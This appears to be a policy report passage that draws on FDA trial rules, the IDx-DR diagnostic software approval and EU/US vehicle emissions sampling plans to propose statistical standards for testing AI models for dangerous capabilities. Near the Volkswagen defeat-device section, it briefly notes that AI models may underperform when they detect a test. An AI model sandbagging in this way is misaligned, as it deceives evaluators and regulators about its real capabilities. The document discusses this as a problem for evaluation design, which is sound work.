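US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug has its claimed effect. A company can't sell the drug without this evidence, so uncertainty counts against the company. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes the usual statistical test. The company calculates the probability that an ineffective drug would do at least as well by chance, which must be no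 more than 2.5%. This is half of the familiar two-sided 5% level, because the other half covers results that favour the comparison group. The international guideline on trial statistics, ICH E9 (1998), recommends the same halving.

The rule-out test in the running example allows a 5% chance of false clearance. Using the drug standard of 2.5% would lower its cut-off from 108 correct answers to 105.

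The company must also specify its main analysis in advance, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results. The plan defines exactly which effect the trial estimates and how to handle missing data, such as results from patients who drop out. AI tests also have missing data, such as answers to questions the model refuses. If the model in the running example refused ten of the 200 questions, counting refusals as wrong would give 57%, leaving them out would give 114 of 190, or exactly 60%, and counting them as right would give 62%. Without a plan, the developer could count refusals in whichever way gave the verdict it wanted. FDA also wants companies to plan checks of whether their conclusion holds under other plausible assumptions.

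A public register makes it harder to hide failed trials. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most trials beyond the earliest phase on ClinicalTrials.gov and post the results, generally within a year of completion. Compliance is imperfect. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

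### Two trials or one

Congress introduced the effectiveness requirement in 1962, and the FDA interpreted it as requiring two trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial. Its chance of succeeding in two independent trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

That figure assumes the company runs only two trials. If it ran five and submitted the best two, a useless drug would have about a 1 in 170 chance of producing two successes. The register and the FDA's policy of considering all relevant trials are meant to prevent this.

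Since 1997, the law has also allowed approval on one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease. Kaplan found that from 2017, approvals most often rested on one study. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, made one trial the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they argue that scientists now understand drug mechanisms well enough to rely less on repetition, and that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. They add that two trials with a poor comparison group can both mislead. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is short-term.

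Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. A critic quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* called the policy inconsistent with recent refusals in which the agency had asked for more evidence.

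The June draft guidance describes the policy in more detail. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that it could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify requiring a second trial. Makary and Prasad had left their posts by then. The guidance was still a draft in August. In December the agency was again getting an acting commissioner, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (2026).

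The draft does not treat 2.5% as enough in every case. FDA points out that the risk of a wrong approval also depends on how plausible the drug was beforehand. If a share π of tested drugs work, the share of successful drugs that are useless is

(1 − π) × α ÷ ( (1 − π) × α + π × power )

where α is the chance that a useless drug succeeds. The table assumes 90% power in each trial.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless share of successes, one trial | Useless share of successes, two trials |
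|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

Relying on one trial is reasonable for a drug with strong scientific support but risky for one that is unlikely to work. Requiring success in two trials, however, would reject 19% of effective drugs, compared with 10% for a single trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted single trials under guidance from 2001, but usually expects evidence considerably stronger than the 5% level.

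Requiring an AI model to pass two separate 200-question rule-out tests would falsely clear a model with a true score of 60% about once in 400 times. It would clear a model with a true score of 50% about 78% of the time. A single 400-question test with a similar error rate would clear that model about 87% of the time, so splitting the questions reduces power somewhat. The better reason for a second test is to catch systematic error. FDA considers two trials with different designs potentially more persuasive than two identical ones, because an unrecognised flaw is less likely to affect both. A second AI test should therefore come from another evaluator and use different questions and prompts.

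### Bayesian trials

Bayesian methods have had a limited role in the main trials of new drugs, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. FDA issued draft guidance on them in January 2026. In FDA's *Guidance Recap Podcast*, staff explain that a trial may succeed if the drug's effect is likely enough to exceed a set value. They add that the usual error-rate rule may not suit trials that borrow earlier data.

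The company can't choose its prior after seeing the results. According to FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), it should justify the prior in the trial protocol and submit the details early enough for discussion. One option in the draft is to set the success criterion so that the trial keeps a conventional false-positive rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, calls that unpromising because mixing Bayesian and conventional approaches can cause confusion. For a danger threshold, though, this option would let a developer use results from earlier models while the regulator kept a limit on false clearance.

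### Several endpoints and interim looks

A trial often measures several outcomes, or endpoints. FDA guidance from 2022 distinguishes cases by what counts as success:

- If success on either of two endpoints is enough, the company must divide the error allowance between them, as in a Bonferroni correction.
- If the drug must succeed on both, each test can use the full 2.5%. But a drug with a 90% chance on each endpoint would succeed on both only 81% of the time if the results were independent.
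- If the company tests endpoints in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, each can also use the full 2.5%.

A safety framework that requires a model to be below its threshold in every area resembles a drug trial in which both endpoints must succeed. With four rule-out tests, each can keep its 5% limit, because a model that is dangerous in one area must still pass the test for that area. However, requiring a pass on every test increases false alarms. A safe model with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all four only 41% of the time if the results were independent.

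ICH E9 calls for companies to plan interim looks at a drug trial's results in advance and keep those results confidential. An independent committee usually examines the data without showing them to the company or the doctors treating patients. Brannath and Fischer note that adaptive designs can also let researchers choose among treatments, endpoints or groups of patients partway through a trial. AI developers normally see every score as it arrives, so copying the drug rules would mean giving someone else control of the results.

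### How regulators justified a margin for dabigatran

A non-inferiority margin should be small enough that a drug that passes is still better than no treatment. One example is dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010 to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Its main trial, RE-LY, compared it with an older drug, warfarin.

FDA guidance derives a margin from six earlier trials of warfarin. The estimated stroke rate with warfarin was 36% of the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 25% to 53%. To be cautious, the agency uses the upper end of that interval, 52.7% before rounding. At that value, people without warfarin have 1 ÷ 0.527, or 1.9, times as many strokes as people taking it, so a new drug with 1.9 times warfarin's stroke rate might have no effect. Requiring the new drug to keep half of warfarin's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives a margin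 of √1.9, or 1.38.

RE-LY used a margin of 1.46, derived from a similar calculation. The upper confidence limits were 1.11 for the lower dose of dabigatran and 0.82 for the higher dose, so both doses would have passed with either margin.

No comparable record links test scores to harm for AI models, so a five-point margin against a reference model would have a much weaker basis than a margin in a drug trial. FDA warns that a non-inferiority result can mean that both drugs worked in the trial or that neither did. Two AI models may likewise get the same score because both are safe or because the evaluator prompted both badly. Including a third model known to be more capable would show whether the test can detect a difference.

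### When regulators depart from the test

Statistical success does not guarantee approval. The effect must also be large enough to matter to patients, and the benefits must outweigh the risks. RE-LY tested two doses of dabigatran. European regulators approved both, but the FDA approved only the higher one because its reviewers could not identify a group of patients for whom the lower dose offered a better balance of benefits and risks.

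The FDA has also approved a drug whose trials disagreed. Biogen tested aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in two identically designed trials and stopped both in 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. In later data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit. None of the FDA's outside advisers agreed that the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021, under a programme for serious diseases, because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients.

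The case for such flexibility is that refusing a drug that works also harms people. The FDA says many patients with serious illnesses will accept less certainty for earlier access. Critics of aducanumab's approval objected that the favourable analysis came after the trials had stopped and that nobody had shown that removing plaques slowed Alzheimer's. The EMA's expert committee recommended refusing the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

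The argument for flexibility is weaker for dangerous AI capabilities. A patient can choose to take a drug with uncertain effects, but the victims of an attack planned with a model's help would not have accepted the risk.

### An AI system that diagnoses eye disease

IDx-DR is the closest existing case to a pass–fail AI test under a drug-style regulator. This software analyses photographs of the retina and determines, without a doctor reading them, whether a person has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, by Abràmoff and colleagues, describes a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and compared the software's diagnoses with those of an expert reading centre.

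| Measure | Goal set in advance | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased people it detected) | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without the disease it cleared) | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) gave slightly different figures at the time of the decision, 87.3% and 89.5%, which also exceed both goals.

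The specificity result is convincing because the whole interval is above the goal. The sensitivity estimate is also above its goal, but its interval extends below it. Only 198 participants had the disease, and software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would do at least this well about one time in five. The trial would have needed about 2,000 people with the disease, or more than 8,000 participants at the same prevalence, to have an 80% chance of showing that a true sensitivity of 87.2% was above 85% at the usual 2.5% level.

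The authorisation was still defensible because the software brought testing to clinics without eye specialists, and people who test negative are told to return in 12 months, which gives another chance to catch a missed case. A false clearance of a dangerous AI model may be much harder to reverse.

The decision also created a category for later devices. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* places retinal diagnostic software in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The rules for this category, quoted in part in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, require manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results. They set no minimum values but require a confidence interval for every measure. Manufacturers must also justify treating several samples from one patient as independent. The EU's Code of Practice does not set requirements for confidence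 intervals or related statistical issues as explicitly.

A later device can qualify by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics, version 2.3 of IDx-DR did so in 2022 using data from the original trial, with a sensitivity of 87.7% and an interval of 82.2% to 92.0%. Reusing the data makes the two versions easier to compare, but anything unusual about those patients affects both results.

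Developers have also tested rival systems and newer versions on new patients. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of a rival system with over 1,200 patients in total. IDx-DR's successor works with a cheaper handheld camera, and its makers designed a new study with the FDA's advice on endpoints and statistical tests. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* calls the study preregistered, but enrolment began on 3 March 2023 and the study was not registered until 29 March. An AI testing register would need to record both when the developer filed its plan and when testing began.

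### What carries over to dangerous-capability tests

Advance plans, public registration and independent review would transfer easily to AI evaluations, since none of them requires extra test questions. A developer could file its threshold, decision rule and treatment of refusals, then give a regulator the result for each question so that the regulator could repeat the analysis. The public register could omit the questions.

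The regulated product is harder to define for AI than for drugs. Each batch of a drug should match the one in the trial, but a developer may change a model's prompts, tools or safeguards every week. The retinal software rules require manufacturers to have a protocol that describes how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A similar protocol for AI models could list the changes that require a new test, although developers would struggle to predict the effects of some changes.

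AI tests also rarely measure the outcome that matters. A drug trial can count strokes or deaths, while a score on biology questions is, in medical terms, a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the real outcome. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Biology scores may not meet that condition, since access to leading AI models did not clearly improve novices' success in the 2025 laboratory trial. Nobody can run a trial that counts biological attacks, so AI regulators would have to rely on surrogates even where drug regulators would prefer a direct measure.

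The biggest difference is that the main test of a drug is meant to show a benefit, while a dangerous-capability test is meant to show the absence of danger. Copying the drug test without reversing its null hypothesis would put the burden of proof on the regulator and reward developers for running small tests. A rule-out test avoids both problems.

Drug safety offers a closer precedent. In 2008, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.8. Makers eventually had to show that it was below 1.3, often with a larger trial after approval. If a drug has no effect on risk, a trial needs about 120 events to have a 90% chance of meeting the first limit and about 610 to have the same chance of meeting the second. The FDA dropped this uniform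 requirement in 2020. The two limits let drugs reach patients while evidence accumulated. That would be harder to justify for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not withdraw it.

Even drug regulators cannot rule out rare harms before approval. For long-term treatments of conditions that are not life-threatening, an ICH guideline suggests that about 1,500 people take the drug before it is approved. If none of them suffers a particular harm, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 500, according to the rule of three at 95% confidence.

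### Proposals for an FDA-style regime

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed drawing on the FDA's model in *Safe before sale* (2023), including its requirement that developers prove their products are safe. Kaur argues more narrowly for medicine's statistical methods. Early drug regulators treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide led to demands for registered trials with adequate statistical power. Kaur wants AI evaluators to adopt the same standards before a similar failure forces them to.

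In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that a simple application of approval rules would suit the most advanced models. They point out that the regulated product is hard to define and that some harms are too uncertain to be assigned reliable probabilities. Without such probabilities, a regulator can't compare the expected harm of a false clearance with that of a false alarm. It can still limit how often a model above a stated test threshold passes, but experts would have to defend the choice of threshold on other grounds.

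## Vehicle emissions testing as a model

Vehicle regulators test against limits set by law. In the European Union, for example, a new diesel car may emit no more than 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre. Authorities can't test every car, so they judge a whole vehicle type from a few, even though readings vary between cars. Their rules specify in advance how many cars to test, what to calculate and when to stop. The EU's Code of Practice leaves all of these choices to AI developers.

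### Three stages of checking

The first stage is type approval, in which the manufacturer shows a national authority that a prototype meets the limits. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), known as Euro 7, requires a laboratory test and a demonstration drive on the road for cars. The manufacturer also declares that all versions of the vehicle type comply.

The factory could still build cars dirtier than the prototype. Authorities therefore check both new vehicles selected at the manufacturer's premises (conformity of production) and vehicles already on the road (in-service conformity). Under Euro 7, cars must meet the limits for 160,000 km or eight years, whichever comes first, and slightly looser limits for some time afterwards. The authority that approved a car must run its own in-service tests, and the Commission and recognised outside organisations may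 run others.

An older international rule, UN Regulation 83, relies more on the manufacturer. Under the 2012 text on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer collects in-service data from at least two countries with substantially different driving conditions, and normally starts a new check at least every 18 months. The authority can accept the data, ask for more or order its own tests. If a car exceeds a limit, the manufacturer may inspect it, and the result doesn't count if the cause was outside the manufacturer's control, such as an owner using leaded petrol.

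The EU's in-service checks once covered only the laboratory test. When the EU added road tests, it changed the maximum sample size and the pass and fail criteria to limit the extra work, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

### A sampling plan for 3 to 32 cars

UN Regulation 83 includes a sequential plan for checking conformity of production. The EU no longer relies on this plan, and its representative said at a 2022 UN meeting, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that it uses a different approach. But a UNECE flowchart for the newer UN Regulation 154 has the same structure, and the older plan is short enough to work through in full.

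1. The authority picks three cars at random, and the manufacturer may not adjust them.
2. For each pollutant, the authority calculates a statistic from the readings.
3. If the statistic is above 3.327, the cars pass for that pollutant. If it is below −4.724, they fail. Otherwise, the authority tests another car and recalculates.
4. Both cut-offs fall by about 0.066 with each extra car. At the 32nd car they meet at −2.112, which forces a verdict.

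The statistic is

statistic = Σ (L − xᵢ) ÷ s

where L is the natural logarithm of the limit, xᵢ is the natural logarithm of the reading for car i, and s is the standard deviation of the logged readings across production. The manufacturer supplies s, and if the authority isn't satisfied with the figure, it uses a different procedure. Each car below the limit adds to the total and each car above it subtracts, in proportion to its distance from the limit.

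Suppose the limit is 80 mg/km and s is 0.2, so readings typically differ from the average by about 20%. The readings below are invented.

| Car | Reading (mg/km) | Added to the statistic | Running total | Pass above | Fail below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | +0.67 | 0.67 | – | – | Continue |
| 2 | 86 | −0.36 | 0.31 | – | – | Continue |
| 3 | 66 | +0.96 | 1.27 | 3.327 | −4.724 | Continue |
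| 4 | 62 | +1.27 | 2.54 | 3.261 | −4.790 | Continue |
| 5 | 68 | +0.81 | 3.35 | 3.195 | −4.856 | Pass |

The cars pass even though one of them exceeded the limit. With the same s, three cars averaging less than about 64 mg/km would have passed immediately, and three averaging more than about 110 would have failed. The series passes only if it passes for every pollutant, and a failure for one is enough to reject it. Once the series passes for one pollutant, later readings can't reverse that.

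The plan specifies two error rates. If 40% of the cars in production exceed the limit, the series should pass 95% of the time, so the manufacturer has a 5% risk of an unwarranted rejection. If 65% exceed it, the series should pass 10% of the time. The cut-offs are exactly those of Wald's test for choosing between these two shares. If there is still no decision at 32 cars, the result depends on which share fits the readings better.

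A manufacturer can therefore pass with many cars over the limit. If exactly half of production exceeded it, the series would pass about 70% of the time. A series that reached the 32nd car could pass with an average reading of about 81 mg/km, slightly above the limit.

### How many failures US audits tolerate

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a "selective enforcement audit" of engines or equipment coming off a production line. Under the rules in eCFR's *Selective Enforcement Auditing*, the manufacturer pays for the tests. The audit counts the engines that exceed the emissions limit, rather than measuring how far each engine is from it. The table shows some of the cut-offs for engine families with projected sales of at least 500.

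| Engines tested | Failures that allow a pass | Failures that require more tests | Failures that fail the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 to 5 | – |
| 10 | 3 or fewer | 4 to 8 | 9 or more |
| 20 | 8 or fewer | 9 to 13 | 14 or more |
| 40 | 18 or fewer | 19 to 23 | 24 or more |
| 60 | 32 or fewer | None | 33 or more |

An engine family can pass even after 32 of 60 engines (53%) have failed. The rules describe the cut-offs as based on an "acceptable quality level" of 40% and don't state error rates. But except in the last few rows of the table, the cut-offs match a Wald test that compares failure rates of 40% and 65%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. In effect, the US plan applies the UN plan for cars to counts of failed engines.

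European rules for heavy-duty engines in service are somewhat stricter. The plan in *Conformity of in-service engines or vehicles* (2020) starts with three engines and also counts failures. A group with 20% defective engines should pass 90% of the time, and one with 60% should pass 10% of the time.

This tolerance is easier to defend for air pollution than for dangerous capabilities. Air quality depends on total emissions, so a car slightly below the limit can offset one slightly above it. The US rules also automatically suspend each failing engine's certificate until the manufacturer has fixed and retested it, even if the engine family passes.

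If the whole engine family fails, EPA may suspend its certificate. The manufacturer can then sell new engines only if it shows that each one complies, or if EPA conditionally reinstates the certificate. In return for reinstatement, the manufacturer must promise to recall the engines if later tests show that they don't comply.

Using the US cut-offs in AI testing would produce a lenient rule. If a regulator counted each correct answer on a dangerous-capability test as a failure, a model with a true score of 60% (the threshold in the running example) would be cleared about one time in five, compared with one in 20 under the rule-out test. The regulator could keep the procedure but would need to choose stricter error rates.

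### Cars that recognised the laboratory test

A sampling plan controls the error from testing only some of the cars, but it can't detect a fault in the test itself. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking US emissions standards. The company later admitted installing a "defeat device" in a number of diesel vehicles worldwide (Bobek, 2021, *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 10 June 2021*). The device switched the emissions controls on when it detected a laboratory test and off on the road. Later tests found that almost all recent diesel cars and vans in Europe, from many manufacturers, significantly exceeded the NOx limits.

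Suppose every car of one type emits 50 mg/km in the laboratory and 400 mg/km on the road. Under the UN plan, the type would pass after three cars were tested. Testing all 32 in the laboratory would make the authority more confident in this wrong result without revealing the road emissions.

European officials had suspected a gap between laboratory and road emissions for years. The European Commission set up a working group on road tests in January 2011, according to its *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016). Its Joint Research Centre (JRC) was also studying portable instruments before the scandal. The regulation introduced the road test in two phases, first for monitoring only and later with binding limits. Manufacturers also still had to pass the laboratory test.

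Euro 7 bans any device or strategy that makes a vehicle appear compliant under test when it isn't compliant in use. AI developers face a similar problem with models that underperform when they detect a test, although a model can do this without being designed to. Testing models under ordinary conditions of use would make a test harder to recognise, much as road tests do for cars.

### How an allowance for instrument error loosened the limit

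Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment, so the Commission allowed higher readings on the road. It multiplied the legal limit by a "conformity factor" of 1 plus a margin. The 2016 rules defined the margin as an allowance for the portable equipment's extra measurement uncertainty and required an annual review. Manufacturers could also request a much higher temporary factor, which applied until January 2020 for new vehicle types and January 2021 for all new cars.

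The table applies the factors to a diesel car's limit of 80 mg/km. The last two factors come from DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments*.

| Rule | Conformity factor | Highest road reading that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary factor, 2016 rules | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Final factor, 2016 rules | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Later revision | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

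Suppose the instrument is accurate to within 10% and a car really emits 100 mg/km. The readings will be between 90 and 110 mg/km, so the car will always pass under the first three factors and always fail under the last. Manufacturers who knew the allowance was larger than the real error could design cars to emit more than 80 mg/km.

The direction of the allowance matters as much as its size. To be sure a car met the limit, a regulator using the same instrument would accept only readings of 72 mg/km or less. The conformity factor instead gave the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt by allowing readings above the limit, as guarded rejection does.

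Paris, Brussels and Madrid won a court challenge to the 2016 rules in December 2018. The General Court of the European Union ruled that the Commission could set test procedures but could not change the limit itself, and that the factors did change it (*The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris*, 2018). The court added that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car met the standard.

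The Commission, Germany and Hungary appealed. The Commission argued that it had changed only the method of checking the limit, and that adding a road test to the laboratory test could not weaken the rules. The European car manufacturers' association said the factors were needed to account for technical and statistical uncertainty. This was a reasonable argument for some allowance, since a car emitting exactly 80 mg/km would otherwise fail about half the time by chance.

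Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, accepted that the road test had probably improved matters in practice. But the law had always required cars to meet the 80 mg/km limit, so the relevant comparison was with full compliance rather than the poor compliance of 2016. He also cited a European Parliament inquiry that had called the factor "not justifiable from a technical perspective".

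In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling because the cities had no right to bring the case. The rules did not directly concern the cities, which could still restrict traffic, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022). The court did not decide whether the Commission had been allowed to set such high factors.

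The margin shrank as evidence accumulated. A review of more than 550 tests supported cutting it from 0.43 to 0.23, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) reduced it further, based on two JRC reports. Under that regulation, the final road result must meet the legal limit itself, and authorities use the margin to calculate that result.

For trucks and buses, Euro 7 instead builds the allowance into the limit itself. It sets their conformity factor to 1.0 and their road limit to 260 milligrams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, 30% above the laboratory limit of 200. The Parliament and the Council adopted this figure themselves, which answers the General Court's objection about who had the power to set the allowance but doesn't show that 30% is the right amount.

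For cars, Euro 7 keeps the limits of 80 mg/km for diesel and 60 for petrol, and refers to a UN regulation for the road-test method. The original proposal stated that road tests no longer needed conformity factors. A parliamentary amendment recorded by Parltrack (2023) proposed deleting that statement, and it does not appear in the adopted regulation.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a safety margin. Multiplying the 60% danger threshold by 1.10 gives 66%, the same cut-off as a rule that puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Multiplying it by 1.43 gives 86%. A developer could call either cut-off an allowance for measurement error, but both would pass models well above the threshold. The EU's Code avoids this by calling for a safety margin, but a rule should also state whether the margin goes above or below the threshold.

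The European margin had two useful features, a definition that linked it to a specific source of error and a review schedule. When the instruments proved more accurate than the margin allowed for, the Commission had a clear reason to reduce it. A regulator has less to check when a margin is described only as "appropriate".

### What AI regulators could copy

Current rules do not apply vehicle sampling plans to AI, but each stage of vehicle testing has a rough counterpart in AI evaluation.

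| Vehicle check | Possible AI check |
|---|---|
| Type approval of a prototype | Test of the version that the developer plans to release |
| Conformity of production | Test of the version that customers actually receive, including its current safeguards |
| In-service conformity | Regular retests with newer prompts, tools and compute budgets |

The production check would be useful because a developer can change a model's instructions or safeguards after the release test, or serve a compressed version to save money. An outside evaluator could buy access as an ordinary customer and run a short sequential test. The in-service check would be useful because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities long after its release.

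A published plan also lets outsiders check the mathematics. At the 2022 UN meeting, an industry body proposed correcting a formula in UN Regulation 83 that applies when the manufacturer's standard deviation is missing or unsatisfactory. Outsiders could not find such an error in a decision rule that an AI developer keeps private.

Regulators could also copy the "continue" zone. In the running example, a score of 57% on 200 questions would lead to testing on more questions instead of an argument about what the score means. The plan would also set the maximum number of questions and the verdict if testing reaches that maximum without a decision.

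The US rules on retesting would apply to AI evaluations with little change. After an engine family fails, the manufacturer may test each engine up to three times in total, but it must test every engine the same number of times. The equivalent for an AI test would be to rerun all the questions, not only those where a different answer would help the developer. The manufacturer must also report any invalid tests and explain why they were invalid.

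EPA can also set aside a manufacturer's results for an engine if EPA's own results differ substantially. The manufacturer can have its data reinstated by showing that EPA made an error. The EU's Code has no procedure for such conflicts. A similar rule would settle which result counts when, for example, a developer reports 57% and the AI Office gets 65%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Emissions tests sample cars of one type to measure the slight variation between them. Copies of an AI model normally have exactly the same weights, so testing a second copy reveals little beyond run-to-run variance. An AI test instead samples questions, which differ far more than cars from the same production line. Each car's reading also shows how far it is from the limit, while most questions are only marked right or wrong. Three cars can be enough for a verdict, but a score based on three questions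 would have a standard error of about 29 points.

Emissions are also a physical quantity, so a milligram of NOx means the same thing in every laboratory and will still mean the same thing in ten years. A score of 60% on a dangerous-capability test depends on the questions, and a regulator that replaced them would have to work out what score on the new test represents the same danger. NOx is harmful in itself, whereas a score on a biology test is only a proxy for harm.

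The most serious difference is that AI evaluators have no reference instrument for measuring a model's full ability. Engineers can run a portable emissions analyser alongside laboratory equipment and measure how far apart the readings are, which gives regulators a factual basis for the margin. AI evaluators can retest a model with better prompts, but even the retest may fall short of the model's full ability. Europe reduced its margin for portable instruments as the evidence improved, whereas a margin for under-elicitation might have to grow as evaluators discovered how much earlier tests had missed.
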